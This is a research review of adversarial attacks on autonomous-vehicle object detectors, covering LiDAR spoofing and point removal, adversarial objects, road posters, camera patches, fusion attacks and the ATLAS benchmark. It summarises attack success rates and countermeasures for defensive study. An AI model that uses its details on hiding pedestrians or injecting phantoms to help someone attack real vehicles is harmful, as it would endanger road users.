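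To test whether detectors check for such a reason, the researchers took 100 partly hidden cars from KITTI and moved their points to a spot 5 to 8 m ahead, with nothing in between. A real car there would have returned far more points. Apollo 5.0, PointPillars and PointRCNN still detected all of them, and in nearly every case the confidence score changed by less than 10%. The researchers repeated the test with 100 cars from more than 30 m away. The detectors again found every car, and the scores changed even less.

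Sun, Cao and colleagues attribute this to convolutions, which respond to patterns within a small neighbourhood. The object that hides part of a car usually stands some distance from it, so the network learns to infer a whole car from its visible part without learning that something must be hiding the rest.

This gave them a black-box attack. They added sparse sets of car points, either recorded or generated from a 3D car model, in front of the vehicle. With more than 60 points, the attack success rate exceeded 80% on all three detectors. By contrast, 20 sets of points that the 2019 method optimised against Apollo 5.0 all failed on PointPillars and PointRCNN. The researchers' equipment could by now inject up to 200 points across 10°, but they too added most of the points digitally and ran only preliminary tests with a laser.

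### Longer distances and moving cars

The number of points attackers could inject grew quickly after that. *PLA-LiDAR* (Jin et al., 2023) injected up to 4,200 points and produced false detections at rates of 51% to 98% on PointPillars and SECOND, according to *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse et al., 2026). *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang et al., 2025) used electromagnetic interference instead of laser light. The interference disturbs the sensor's receiving circuit, monitoring sensors and beam steering, and it injected 16,000 points, according to *ATLAS*.

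In the same period, *PLA-LiDAR* and *You Can't See Me* (Cao and others, 2023) showed that removal attacks had become practical. These attacks make the LiDAR register an object's points far behind the object, or so close to the sensor that they fall below its minimum range. Either way, the object's true location looks empty.

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) reviewed the earlier physical tests. They found none from further than 15 m, none against a vehicle moving faster than 5 km/h, and none against a vehicle controlled by driving software.

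Their own device stood beside a private road and automatically aimed at a LiDAR on an approaching car from up to 110 m away. A person drove the car at up to 60 km/h. The attack was meant to hide a pedestrian standing beside the lane, 10 m from the device. The table gives the results at 60 km/h for two recent LiDARs, each with its own detector.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon: detected without attack | Livox Horizon: attack success | Hesai AT128: detected without attack | Hesai AT128: attack success |
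|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 32% | 27% |

In the Horizon results, the detector found the pedestrian in every measurement between 10 and 40 m without an attack. Under attack, it almost always missed the pedestrian until the car was 20 m away, which is the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time.

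On the AT128, the results beyond 50 m are just as clear, but those at close range are less clear. Between 20 and 30 m, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with no attack, so a 50% success rate is not evidence that the attack had any effect. The samples are also small. The researchers made four runs at each speed. A car at 60 km/h covers 10 m in 0.6 seconds, or six sweeps at ten sweeps a second, so each percentage under attack is based on about 24 sweeps.

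To hide the pedestrian, the attack apparently had to remove at least 95% of their points. A simulation by You and colleagues suggests that a more selective attacker could succeed by altering less of the data. They divided the LiDAR's view into 1° slices and altered the slices of a nearby car that mattered most to the detector. PointPillars missed every car once they had altered the 30 most important slices, compared with 50 when they chose slices at random. Their attacker can switch individual slices on and off, which is more precise control than has been demonstrated with a roadside device.

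Sato and colleagues also injected a phantom wall in front of a car travelling at 60 km/h. The sensor registered an average of 1,016 false points when the wall was 20 to 30 m away, and 248 at 50 to 60 m. An injection attack doesn't have to last as long as a removal attack, because a phantom that appears for a few sweeps may already trigger hard braking, while a removal attack has to keep a pedestrian hidden continuously.

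Finally, they attacked a small vehicle running Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped 7 m short of an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into the car at about 5 km/h when the car's points were removed. In the injection test, it stopped from 15 km/h in front of a phantom wall and stayed there until the attack ended. The vehicle found obstacles by grouping neighbouring points and didn't use a neural 3D detector, so the collision shows the effect of missing points but not whether one 3D detector copes better than another.

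Whether removal would cause a collision in other settings depends on the rest of the vehicle. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists conditions for a collision, including a nearly continuous attack and sensor fusion dominated by LiDAR. It also lists laser attacks with other aims, such as slowing the detector or distorting the car's estimate of its own position.

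### What newer LiDARs resist

Much of the early work used only one sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) criticised this in *Practical Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* because newer sensors have features that make attacks harder.

Timing randomisation makes a LiDAR's measurements irregular, so an attacker who wants to place a point cannot predict where the sensor is measuring at a given moment. It defeats the laser injection attacks described so far and the removal attacks that shift points to another distance. Guesmi and Shafique list the feature for five of six newer LiDARs and for none of three older ones. Sato and colleagues had to use an older sensor with a regular scan to create their phantom wall.

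High-frequency removal (HFR) is a different kind of removal attack that works despite random timing, because it floods part of the view without having to follow the scan. It is the attack that hid the pedestrian from the Livox Horizon. Some LiDARs counter it with pulse fingerprinting, which checks that a returning pulse is the sensor's own. On two models with this feature, the AT128 and the Hesai XT32, HFR removed no more than about 20% of the points.

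Sato and colleagues then built an adapted version, A-HFR, which uses some knowledge of the target's scan. It removed 100% of the points on the AT128 and 96% on the XT32 over a sector 20° wide. Over 60°, it removed 90% on the AT128 but only 38% on the XT32. A third model with fingerprinting, the Livox Mid-360, did not resist even the ordinary HFR attack.

Manufacturers introduced both features to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other, not for security. Random timing currently makes it hard to inject a carefully shaped phantom, but an attack can still make the sensor miss real objects. The road test conditions also favoured the attacker, because the road was straight and flat and the researchers knew the LiDAR's height in advance. They acknowledge that commercial robotaxis may have their own countermeasures.

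### Objects with a misleading shape

None of these sensor features helps against an adversarial object, because the LiDAR measures the object correctly with its own pulses and every point in the cloud lies on a real surface. The error occurs only when the detector processes the points.

In 2020, Tu and others designed a rooftop object to hide a car from a LiDAR detector. They simulated where the LiDAR's beams would strike the object, added those points to the scene, and changed the object's shape step by step to lower the detector's confidence in the car underneath. They looked for one shape that would work on many cars. In their simulations on KITTI, it hid the car about 80% of the time. Seen from above, the object overlaps the car and shares some of its grid cells, so it can alter the features the detector uses to recognise the car.

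An adversarial shape that works in simulation may fail once someone builds it, because the LiDAR samples it at relatively few points, and those points change with distance and angle. *AE-Morpher* (2024) reconstructs the object so that it stays more effective in the physical world.

An adversarial object doesn't have to be aimed, and it acts on every LiDAR that passes. But the attacker can't switch it off, and both people and cameras can see it, although some objects are designed to fool cameras and LiDAR at once.

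### ATLAS: nine detectors under the same attacks

Most of these studies tested detectors that are now several years old. The *ATLAS* benchmark applies simulated laser attacks to newer ones. Zhang, Panse and colleagues made twelve altered versions of the driving sequences in Waymo's validation set, six with injection attacks and six with removal attacks, totalling more than 460,000 point clouds. In each sequence, attacked and clean data alternate in blocks of 32 sweeps, or 3.2 seconds.

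For injection, the program copies the points of a real vehicle from elsewhere in the Waymo data and places them 15 to 20 m ahead of the car. To respect line of sight, it then removes injected points that lie behind a real surface and real points that lie behind an injected one. Each attack uses 100 to 200, 300 to 500 or 500 to 1,000 points. The phantom vehicle either keeps a constant distance from the moving car or stays at one place on the road, as a parked vehicle would.

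For removal, the program follows one real vehicle and deletes points in a sector centred on it, between 10° and 60° wide. It deletes at least 90% of the sector's points at every width, using rates that Sato and colleagues measured on the AT128. If the benchmark had used the rates for the XT32, the wide sectors would have kept more than half of their points.

*ATLAS* calculates ASR over all attacked targets. An injection succeeds if any predicted box overlaps the phantom's box with an IoU of at least 0.7. A removal succeeds if no predicted box overlaps the real vehicle's box by that much. In the simulation, as in the road tests, the removal attack sometimes fails to fire. The ASR excludes those sweeps, so it measures how detectors respond to a working attack, not how often an attacker would succeed.

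The table gives results for two widths of removal and for the hardest injection setting, a stationary phantom of 500 to 1,000 points. The mAP is Waymo's score for the harder category of objects.

| Detector | Input | Clean mAP | mAP under injection | Injection ASR | Removal ASR, 20° | Removal ASR, 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 sweep | 65.7 | 65.2 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| PHiM | 1 sweep | 68.7 | 68.1 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
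| CenterFormer | 1 sweep | 69.9 | 68.7 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| DSVT | 1 sweep | 74.0 | 71.8 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LoGoNet | 1 sweep and cameras | 68.6 | 67.9 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 sweeps | 69.1 | 68.8 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| MSF-4f | 4 sweeps | 74.7 | 74.5 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| PTT | history of 32 sweeps | 74.9 | 74.9 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| MSF-8f | 8 sweeps | 74.4 | 74.1 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.54 |

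The injection attack barely changes mAP, even when it often succeeds. PTT detected the phantom car in half of the attacked cases, yet its mAP was 74.9 with and without the attack. One false car has little effect on an average over every scene, and half of the sweeps are clean. Across all six injection settings, eight of the nine detectors lost at most 1.3 points of mAP, and DSVT lost 2.3.

A higher confidence threshold would not filter out all the phantom boxes either. For most detectors and settings, at least a fifth of them had a confidence score above 0.7.

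At 20°, the simulation deletes all the points in the sector, which in most cases leaves nothing of the vehicle for a LiDAR detector to find. The high removal figures at that width are therefore of little use for judging the detectors. LoGoNet's 1.00 is more informative because its cameras still had an undisturbed view. LoGoNet uses images to enrich the LiDAR features and does not check one sensor against the other. The detectors differ more at 60°, where a tenth of the points survive and ASR ranges from 0.50 to 0.77.

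### Are more accurate detectors easier to fool?

Zhang, Panse and colleagues conclude that detectors that score higher on clean data resist removal attacks better but are fooled by injection attacks more often. Their rankings of the nine detectors on the two kinds of attack were inversely related (R² = 0.87).

The number of sweeps explains the injection results better than accuracy does. All four detectors that use several sweeps have an injection ASR of at least 0.45, and all five that use one have at most 0.37. DSVT is much more accurate than CenterPoint-4f, yet less vulnerable to injection. The cleanest comparison is between the two versions of CenterPoint, where using four sweeps instead of one raised the injection ASR from 0.32 to 0.45 and lowered the removal ASR at 60° from 0.77 to 0.59. MSF and PTT both start from boxes that CenterPoint-4f proposes, so the four detectors with several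 sweeps are not independent cases.

The definition of ASR may add to the pattern. A box 1 m out of place can fail the 0.7 rule, as in the earlier example of the 4 m car. This counts as a failed attack if the box belongs to a phantom, but as a successful removal if it belongs to a real, thinned-out car. A detector that fits its boxes more tightly will therefore look weaker against injection and stronger against removal, even if it reports the same objects. Sun, Cao and colleagues used a looser rule, counting an attack as successful if a vehicle was detected at the target location, which is one reason their 80% is not comparable with these figures.

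Other evidence, however, supports a link with accuracy. Sun, Cao and colleagues attacked PointPillars and PointRCNN at intermediate stages of training and found that ASR increased as average precision improved. Both networks use a single sweep, so the number of sweeps can't have caused the increase.

### The pasted-object explanation

Zhang, Panse and colleagues consider two explanations for the weakness against injection. Detectors with a memory may accept a false object once and then carry the error forward. The weakness may also come from ground-truth sampling, a common training method in which developers copy the points of labelled objects from one scene into another to give the network more examples. A pasted car may stand where a LiDAR could not have recorded those points. In effect, the method injects points during training and trains the network to classify them as a car.

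Errors carried over from earlier sweeps seem to be a small part of the problem. In the removal tests, the attack success rate against CenterPoint-4f was about 0.47 after one attacked sweep and about 0.9 once all four of its sweeps were affected. When the newest sweep was clean, the rate fell to about 0.15, although the other three still contained the attack. PTT recovered just as abruptly. These detectors evidently give most weight to the current sweep.

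To separate the explanations further, the researchers added a memory module to PHiM, a detector that processes each sweep sector by sector. The module, Latent Occupancy Tracking (LOT), predicts from earlier sectors which parts of the next one should be occupied, and averages the prediction with the observation:

X_final = 0.5 · X_current + 0.5 · X_forecast.

It then discards low-confidence voxels before the detector runs. This test used a twentieth of the Waymo data for training and a fifth of the attacked data for evaluation.

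LOT lowered the ASR in all six removal settings, by about 2 percentage points on average and 4.6 at most. Under injection, the ASR rose in five of the six settings (for example, from 0.244 to 0.302 with a medium-sized stationary phantom) and fell slightly in the sixth. The researchers argue that errors can't have built up over time in this test, because the attack affects a single sweep. They take the result as support for the explanation based on pasted objects.

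This argument works by elimination, and it does not rule out other explanations. LOT raised PHiM's clean mAP from 49.0 to 54.3, so the detector may have become better at fitting boxes to phantoms as well as to real cars. The module also learned what counts as occupied from the annotated boxes around real objects, so it should classify a phantom built from a real car's points as occupied, whatever the detector's training data contained.

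The older explanation, that detectors ignore occlusion, fits the same results. Sun, Cao and colleagues tried to correct this fault by adding two sets of injected points to every KITTI training scene, in places where nothing could have hidden part of a car, and retraining PointPillars and PointRCNN. The attack success rate (ASR) fell only from 83.6% to 70.1% for PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% for PointRCNN, and accuracy on the hardest objects dropped by more than 10%. They concluded that these architectures can't learn occlusion properly. If so, leaving pasted objects out of the training data would help only a little. But the two explanations are compatible, since training on cars pasted in without regard for lines of sight also teaches detectors to ignore occlusion. Lang and colleagues used pasted objects when they originally trained PointPillars.

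The direct test would be to train the same detector with and without pasted objects, match the two versions for clean accuracy, and attack both. Zhang, Panse and colleagues report no such comparison. The test would also eventually need real hardware, because the phantoms in *ATLAS* are copied Waymo vehicles and so resemble pasted training objects more closely than a laser's output might. The researchers list validation on physical spoofing equipment as future work.

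## Attacks on cameras and on camera-LiDAR fusion

An attacker needs a laser or a specially shaped object to mislead a LiDAR, but a printed pattern can be enough to mislead a camera. The pattern might be a patch on the back of a van, a poster on the road or the paintwork of a whole car. Camera-based detectors also have to infer how far away each object is, which is a weakness LiDAR detectors don't have.

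### Getting distance from a flat picture

An object H metres tall and Z metres away appears in the image with a height of about

h = f · H / Z

pixels, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. The detector can measure h but has to estimate H. The margins are narrow. With a focal length of 1,200 pixels, a car 1.5 m tall takes up 60 pixels at 30 m and about 55 at 33 m.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) groups detectors by how they obtain depth. FCOS3D and PGD-Det predict the whole 3D box, including its distance, from a single image. BEVDet and BEVDepth estimate a depth for every pixel, use it to place the image features on a bird's-eye-view grid, and detect objects in the grid. DETR3D, PETR and BEVFormer have no depth map. DETR3D, for example, starts from candidate positions in 3D space, projects each one into the images,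 and collects the image features at the projected points.

In all these designs, the label and the position are separate outputs that depend on partly different evidence. A car's wheels and windows may identify it clearly while its distance remains uncertain. An attacker can therefore change the estimated distance without changing the label "car". The predicted box then moves along the line of sight, because the object's position in the image still determines its direction.

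A small error in estimated depth can turn a correct detection into a miss. If the estimated depth of a car 30 m away is wrong by 10%, its box moves 3 m. For a 4 m car that points along the line of sight, the IoU falls to 1/7, and the box matches at only one of the four nuScenes distance thresholds. Under the 0.7 IoU threshold for vehicles, a depth error of 2.4% is enough for the detection to count as a miss.

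### Two systematic tests

Xie and colleagues attacked the label and the position separately. Their classification attack makes the predicted labels as wrong as possible. Their localisation attack looks for the image change that maximises

(1/N) Σ (‖position error‖₁ + ‖heading error‖₁ + ‖velocity error‖₁),

summed over the N objects in the scene. They ran each attack in two forms. One changes every pixel slightly, by up to 5 (apparently on the usual scale of 0 to 255), in 1 to 50 PGD steps. The other puts a visible patch at the centre of each object. All the attacks were digital.

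The main measure was the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines mAP with five errors measured on the boxes that match a real object: position, size, heading, velocity and attributes, such as whether a car is parked. With all quantities on a scale from 0 to 1,

NDS = (5 · mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))) / 10.

The table gives the score in percent for seven of the 17 model versions. The column for all attacks averages the scores across both aims, both forms and every strength.

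| Detector | Source of depth | Clean | All attacks | Pixel attack on labels | Pixel attack on position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | predicted with the box | 39.5 | 13.4 | 15.4 | 11.0 |
| PGD-Det | predicted with the box | 40.9 | 14.4 | 17.0 | 11.1 |
| BEVDet | depth map | 38.6 | 12.7 | 11.2 | 14.1 |
| BEVDepth | depth map, trained on LiDAR | 41.7 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 16.9 |
| DETR3D | no depth map | 42.2 | 17.6 | 17.0 | 17.1 |
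| PETR | no depth map | 45.5 | 15.3 | 17.1 | 13.2 |
| BEVFormer, with earlier frames | no depth map | 51.8 | 14.5 | 13.3 | 13.1 |

BEVFormer had the highest clean score of all 17 versions but came tenth under attack. The clean scores come from the full nuScenes validation set and the attacked scores from a much smaller subset, so the ratio between them is unreliable. The attacked scores can be compared with each other.

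Detection at an NDS of 15 is also worse than the score suggests. Xie and colleagues attacked DETR3D with a stronger version of PGD that adapts its step size, and after ten steps the NDS was still 13.7. The mAP was only 5.2, which contributes 2.6 points to the NDS. The rest comes almost entirely from the size and attributes of the few boxes that still matched.

In *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested five camera detectors and two fusion detectors. Their attacks targeted each detector's whole training loss instead of treating labels and positions separately. BEVFormer again did best of the camera detectors on clean images, with an mAP of 37.0. When PGD could change each pixel by up to 1 on the scale of 0 to 255, BEVFormer's mAP fell to 6.3, one of the lowest results among the camera detectors. In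 both studies, accuracy on clean images was a poor guide to a camera detector's robustness.

An attacker can sometimes fool a detector without knowing its parameters. Xie and colleagues trained a single patch on many images using one detector, then applied it to other detectors. A patch trained on FCOS3D lowered PETR's mAP by more than 70% compared with a random patch of the same size, so the drop was not merely from covering part of the object.

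### Are bird's-eye-view models weaker?

Two groups disagree about how robust bird's-eye-view models are, although their measurements conflict less than their conclusions. Zhu and colleagues conclude that these models are more vulnerable to adversarial changes. Xie and colleagues conclude that they resist attacks on position better but have no advantage against attacks on labels.

Xie and colleagues gave FCOS3D, PGD-Det, BEVDet and BEVDepth the same image network, ResNet101, which makes the comparison fair. When the pixel attack targeted labels, BEVDet and BEVDepth did worse than the other two, as Zhu and colleagues would expect. When it targeted position, BEVDepth scored 53% higher than PGD-Det. An attack on the whole training loss targets both labels and position, so its result depends on which kind of error is easier to cause.

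The studies also define bird's-eye-view models differently. Xie and colleagues include DETR3D among them, while Zhu and colleagues cite it as an example of a model without a bird's-eye-view representation. DETR3D was among the most robust detectors in Xie and colleagues' study, so moving it from one group to the other changes the comparison.

To explain the weakness, Zhu and colleagues compared DETR3D with BEVFormer, which uses the same image network. PGD disturbed the features from that network by almost the same amount in both (normalised errors of 4.75 and 4.80), so the difference had to arise later. In BEVFormer's grid, the attack raised activity in empty areas and produced many false boxes. DETR3D doesn't build a full grid, which leaves the attacker less to corrupt. The argument is plausible, but the last step relies on visual inspection of feature maps, and the two detectors differ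 in other ways.

The ranking of these two detectors reversed when one patch had to work on every object of a class. With patches covering 5% of each object, BEVFormer kept an mAP of 19.8 and DETR3D 15.5. A physical attacker faces a similar constraint, since a printed patch cannot change from frame to frame. BEVDet and BEVDepth still did worse than FCOS3D against these class-wide patches, so a bird's-eye-view grid alone is weak evidence that a detector is robust.

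Better depth estimates seem to help detectors withstand attacks. BEVDepth differs from BEVDet only in its depth module, which learns from LiDAR measurements. Its average score under attack was 40% higher than BEVDet's with a small image network and 21% higher with a larger one.

### Earlier frames can help or harm

Some detectors combine the current images with features from earlier ones. Xie and colleagues tested such detectors by attacking only the current frame. With a clean earlier frame, BEVDepth scored 21.4 under attack, compared with 14.9 for the version without one, and BEVDet scored 15.9, compared with 10.7. But a patch on a vehicle usually stays in view for many frames, so the features from earlier frames would contain the attack too.

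They tested this by attacking every frame that BEVFormer received. The large version scored 14.5 with memory and 15.9 without it, and they conclude that errors accumulate. Under the same attack, the small version did better with memory, scoring 15.9 compared with 13.2 without it. The error in the stored features grew from 0.11 in the first frame to 0.27 in the third, then levelled off, staying between 0.22 and 0.28 until the eleventh.

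### Patterns that work from many angles

A pattern computed for one photograph may fail when the car has moved a metre. To prevent this, attackers optimise it over many views at once, a method called expectation over transformation. They look for the pattern δ that maximises the average of

A(R(x, δ, t))

over many scenes x and placements t. R draws the pattern into the scene at the given distance and angle, and A measures how well the attack works. R has to be differentiable, so that the attacker can compute how each colour in the pattern affects the detector.

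Li, Lian and Chen (2023), in *Adv3D*, applied this to a whole vehicle. They represented it as a neural radiance field, a network that gives the colour and density at any point in space and can render an image from any viewpoint. They kept the vehicle's shape and changed only its surface to lower the detector's confidence in every box in the scene. The vehicle can hide objects it isn't touching.

The reported results are losses of accuracy instead of a success rate. On nuScenes, the mAP fell from 29.8 to 12.7 for FCOS3D, from 30.8 to 13.3 for BEVDet and from 41.7 to 23.8 for the large BEVFormer. In a control experiment, adding the same vehicle with an ordinary surface lowered BEVDet's mAP to 23.4, because the vehicle covered other objects and any box around it counted as a false detection. About 40% of BEVDet's loss therefore had nothing to do with the adversarial surface.

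The pattern transferred well between detectors. Patterns optimised on four other models lowered BEVDet's score to between 14.0 and 14.8, nearly as low as the pattern optimised on BEVDet itself. Changing only the front, side or rear of the vehicle was almost as effective as changing all of it. Li and colleagues show a physical reproduction in a video but give no measurements for it. They also acknowledge that the lighting on their rendered vehicle doesn't match the scenes.

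### A poster that passes for asphalt

*Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) presents AdvRoad, a method for making a detector report a vehicle where there is only a flat poster on the road. An earlier poster attack, AdvPoster, had success rates of 83% to 93%, but its pattern was conspicuous, whereas AdvRoad's posters look like road surface. The researchers photographed roads from a drone and trained an image generator to make posters that both resemble more than 2,000 pieces of real road and cause the detector to report a vehicle. For each test scene, they adjusted the poster with 30 further gradient steps, keeping it within the range of images the generator can produce.

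The 2,000 digital tests on nuScenes used posters measuring 2 by 4 m, placed between 7 and 10 m from the car. An attack counted as successful if the centre of a predicted box was close enough to the centre of the poster. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Detector and image network | Random pattern, within 2 m | Photo of a real vehicle, within 2 m | AdvRoad, within 2 m | AdvRoad, within 0.5 m |
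|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, ResNet50 | 8.0 | 30.4 | 62.6 | 23.3 |
| BEVDet, Swin-Tiny | 1.7 | 25.7 | 60.2 | 28.8 |
| BEVDet4D, ResNet50 | 3.4 | 45.1 | 49.1 | 17.7 |
| BEVDet4D, Swin-Tiny | 1.4 | 23.4 | 39.1 | 15.7 |
| BEVFormer, ResNet50 | 1.4 | 6.3 | 44.5 | 8.2 |
| BEVFormer, Swin-Tiny | 1.5 | 20.9 | 37.3 | 8.9 |

A flat photo of a vehicle, with no optimisation, fooled one version of BEVDet4D almost as often as AdvRoad did. These detectors evidently can't reliably determine from camera images alone whether an object has any height. The tests also counted every box with a confidence above 0.1, a low threshold, so a planner that ignores weak detections would react to fewer of the phantoms.

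A printed poster can't be adapted to each scene with extra gradient steps. Without those steps, the attack's success rate on BEVDet with ResNet50 fell from 62.6% to 23.4%. Posters made for one detector also worked poorly on others, with success rates as low as 2.4% when Wang and colleagues tested posters made for BEVFormer on the BEVDet family.

The researchers tested physical posters printed on banner fabric. The success rate was 49.4% in sunlight, 28.3% in shade and 19.5% indoors. Wrinkles reduced the success rate only to 40.2%, and partial covering only to 43.8%. The researchers knew the detector's parameters because they had trained it themselves for their own camera and surroundings. They didn't test at night or in rain.

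### One object for two sensors and many frames

Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvMTO*, extended the idea to detectors that use LiDAR and earlier frames, aiming to hide a traffic cone. They modelled the cone as a collection of small, flat, coloured discs, from which they could compute both a camera image and the points a LiDAR would record. Because the cone stays in place while the car moves, the program calculates new points for each earlier LiDAR sweep from the sensor's position at that moment.

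A simulation that handles this step crudely can make an attack look weaker than it is. When the researchers copied the cone's current points into all the earlier sweeps, the attack on the fusion detector BEVFusion succeeded in 58.6% of cases. When they used separate points for each sweep, the attack with the same cone succeeded in 82.3%.

In the main tests, an attack succeeded if it lowered the detector's confidence in a cone from at least 0.3 to below 0.3. Changing only the colours hid the cone from the fusion detector DeepInteraction in 100% of cases, from the camera-only BEVFormer in 85.5%, and from BEVFusion, another fusion detector, in 22.9%. Changing the colours and also moving parts of the surface by up to 10 cm raised the success rate on BEVFusion to 80.7%, but 10 cm is a lot for an object as small as a traffic cone.

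Clean earlier frames gave BEVFormer only limited protection. When its memory contained an ordinary cone and only the current image contained the altered one, the attack still succeeded in more than 70% of cases.

Distance mattered more. In a version trained at several angles, BEVFormer's average confidence in the cone was 0.07 at 6.5 m, the distance used in training, but 0.60 at 10 m. A car driving towards the cone would probably detect it at first, then lose it as it got closer. Cui and colleagues did not test a physical cone, and all their attacks used the detectors' parameters.

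### The case for a second sensor

Using two sensors should make an attack harder, because a phantom made with a laser doesn't appear in the camera image and a poster has no height in the point cloud. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested this by injecting LiDAR points without regard to the camera. Fewer than 1% of these attacks succeeded against some fusion algorithms.

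Fusion also helps when the images are noisy or under attack. Zhu and colleagues found that random noise in the images lowered BEVFusion's mAP only from 68.5 to 63.4. A single-step adversarial attack that changed each pixel value by at most 8 lowered BEVFusion's NDS by 10.0 points, compared with 30.6 for BEVFormer.

The obvious way round this protection is to deceive both sensors. *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR* (Yulong Cao, Ningfei Wang and others, 2021) describes an attack that does so with one physical object. Changing an object's shape alters both its outline and shading in the image and the points that a LiDAR records on it. According to Hallyburton and colleagues, the attack used gradients from the camera and LiDAR models together to find a suitable shape, so it required the target's parameters or a close substitute.

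Cui and colleagues adapted this attack to newer detectors, using one shape for all scenes and leaving the surface colours unchanged. The adapted attack hid the cone from DeepInteraction in 72.5% of cases but from BEVFusion in only 3.0%. These results suggest that a shape that hides an object from one fusion detector may have little effect on another. They don't measure how well the 2021 attack worked on its original targets.

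### Points in line with a real car

Hallyburton and colleagues showed that an attacker can also deceive a fusion system through the LiDAR alone, if the false points agree with the camera image. A box in a camera image does not determine an object's distance, so it corresponds in 3D space to a frustum, a pyramid-shaped region that widens with distance from the camera. Points anywhere in this region project into the same box.

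In the frustum attack, the attacker injects up to 200 LiDAR points in front of or behind a real vehicle, within its frustum. The camera still detects a vehicle in that direction, and the LiDAR points appear to give its distance. The attacker needs to know roughly where the real vehicle is, but nothing about the detector. Points scattered at random, with a standard deviation of half a metre from side to side, worked about as well as points arranged in the outline of a car.

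All eight algorithms in the study, including five that use fusion, were significantly vulnerable to the attack. The researchers ran more than 75 million attack scenarios and showed that the attack is feasible with existing spoofing hardware. The timing randomisation in newer LiDARs should make this attack much harder, as with other injection attacks.

Some systems allow only one 3D box for each camera box, so the attack replaces a vehicle's true position with a false one instead of adding an extra vehicle. Hallyburton and colleagues call this a translation attack. It can make a car brake for a vehicle that is actually far away, or fail to brake for one that is close.

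### Changing only the camera image

Zhiyuan Cheng and others made the opposite point in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, where they compromised fusion detectors by adding patches only to the camera image. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of covering 10% of every object with a patch computed separately for each image. BEVFusion's mAP fell from 68.5 to 29.1, although its point clouds were intact, and TransFusion's fell from 67.2 to 46.5. Patches that had to work on a whole class of objects were much weaker, leaving BEVFusion at 61.4 and TransFusion at 65.0.

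The boxes that still matched objects remained accurate. The part of BEVFusion's NDS that excludes mAP and measures errors in position, size, heading and other properties fell from 37 points on clean data to 35 under the 10% patches. LiDAR apparently kept these boxes in the right place, while the altered images caused the detector to miss or mislabel other objects.

Cui and colleagues separated the influence of the two sensors more directly. They used data from the finished adversarial cone for one sensor at a time and data from an ordinary cone for the other. The figures are the detector's average confidence in the cone, from 0 to 1.

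| Altered data | BEVFusion | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| camera images only | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| LiDAR points only | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| both | 0.18 | 0.02 |

DeepInteraction almost stopped detecting the cone when only the images changed, even though the current LiDAR sweep and ten earlier ones contained points from an ordinary cone. BEVFusion relied more on the points. Cones are small and return few LiDAR points, so cars may be harder to hide this way.

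### Why the other sensor doesn't overrule the false one

In early fusion, the false evidence enters before the detector has decided whether there is an object at all. Khan and colleagues describe the combined input as

F = [φ_img(I); φ_pc(T · PC)],

where I is the image, PC the point cloud, T the calibration that aligns them, and φ_img and φ_pc the networks that extract features. The brackets mean that the program simply joins the two lists of features. A later part of the network turns the joint list into a score. Nothing in this structure requires both sensors to support a box, or lets one veto the other. The network learns how much weight to give each sensor from training data in which they nearly always agree, so it has little reason to learn what to do when one of them is under attack.

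BEVFusion and TransFusion join their features later than this, but they have the same difficulty. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap between the two to when each model uses images. BEVFusion proposes objects from image and LiDAR features together, so a patch can suppress a proposal at the start. TransFusion makes its first proposals from the point cloud alone. This protects it against altered images but makes it more dependent on LiDAR, and it was the weaker of the two when only the points changed. LoGoNet had the same difficulty in the *ATLAS* benchmark, where its intact camera view didn't make up for the missing points.

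In late fusion, the false evidence enters as a finished box. The rule that a LiDAR box and a camera box must overlap in the image limits the frustum attack but doesn't prevent it. If a real vehicle at distance d₂ and a phantom of the same size at a shorter distance d₁ have the same centre in the image, their boxes overlap with an IoU of

(d₁ / d₂)².

With a threshold of 0.5, a phantom can stand in for a car 30 m away if it is at least 21 m away. The camera can't correct the 9 m error because the system relies on the LiDAR for distance.

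The system also needs a rule for boxes that only one sensor reports. If it discards them, an attacker must fool both sensors to create a false object but only one to hide a pedestrian. Keeping them reverses this, so a second sensor can't protect against both attacks through this rule alone.

Some fusion systems work in sequence. Frustum PointNet first finds objects in the camera image and then searches for LiDAR points only inside their frustums. If a patch makes the camera stage miss an object, the object is also missing from the final 3D detections, because the LiDAR stage never processes that part of the scene.

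## Transforming the input before detection

Input transformations do not require retraining the detector, so a manufacturer could add them to an existing car through a software update. But they have worked poorly as defences for images, and some of the reasons also apply to 3D detectors.

### How the method failed on images

Zhang and colleagues list several early defences that transform the input. Dziugaite and others (2016) and Guo and others (2018) compressed images as JPEGs before classifying them. Xu and others (2017) reduced the number of colour levels and smoothed the images, and Li and others (2019) added random noise to the pixels.

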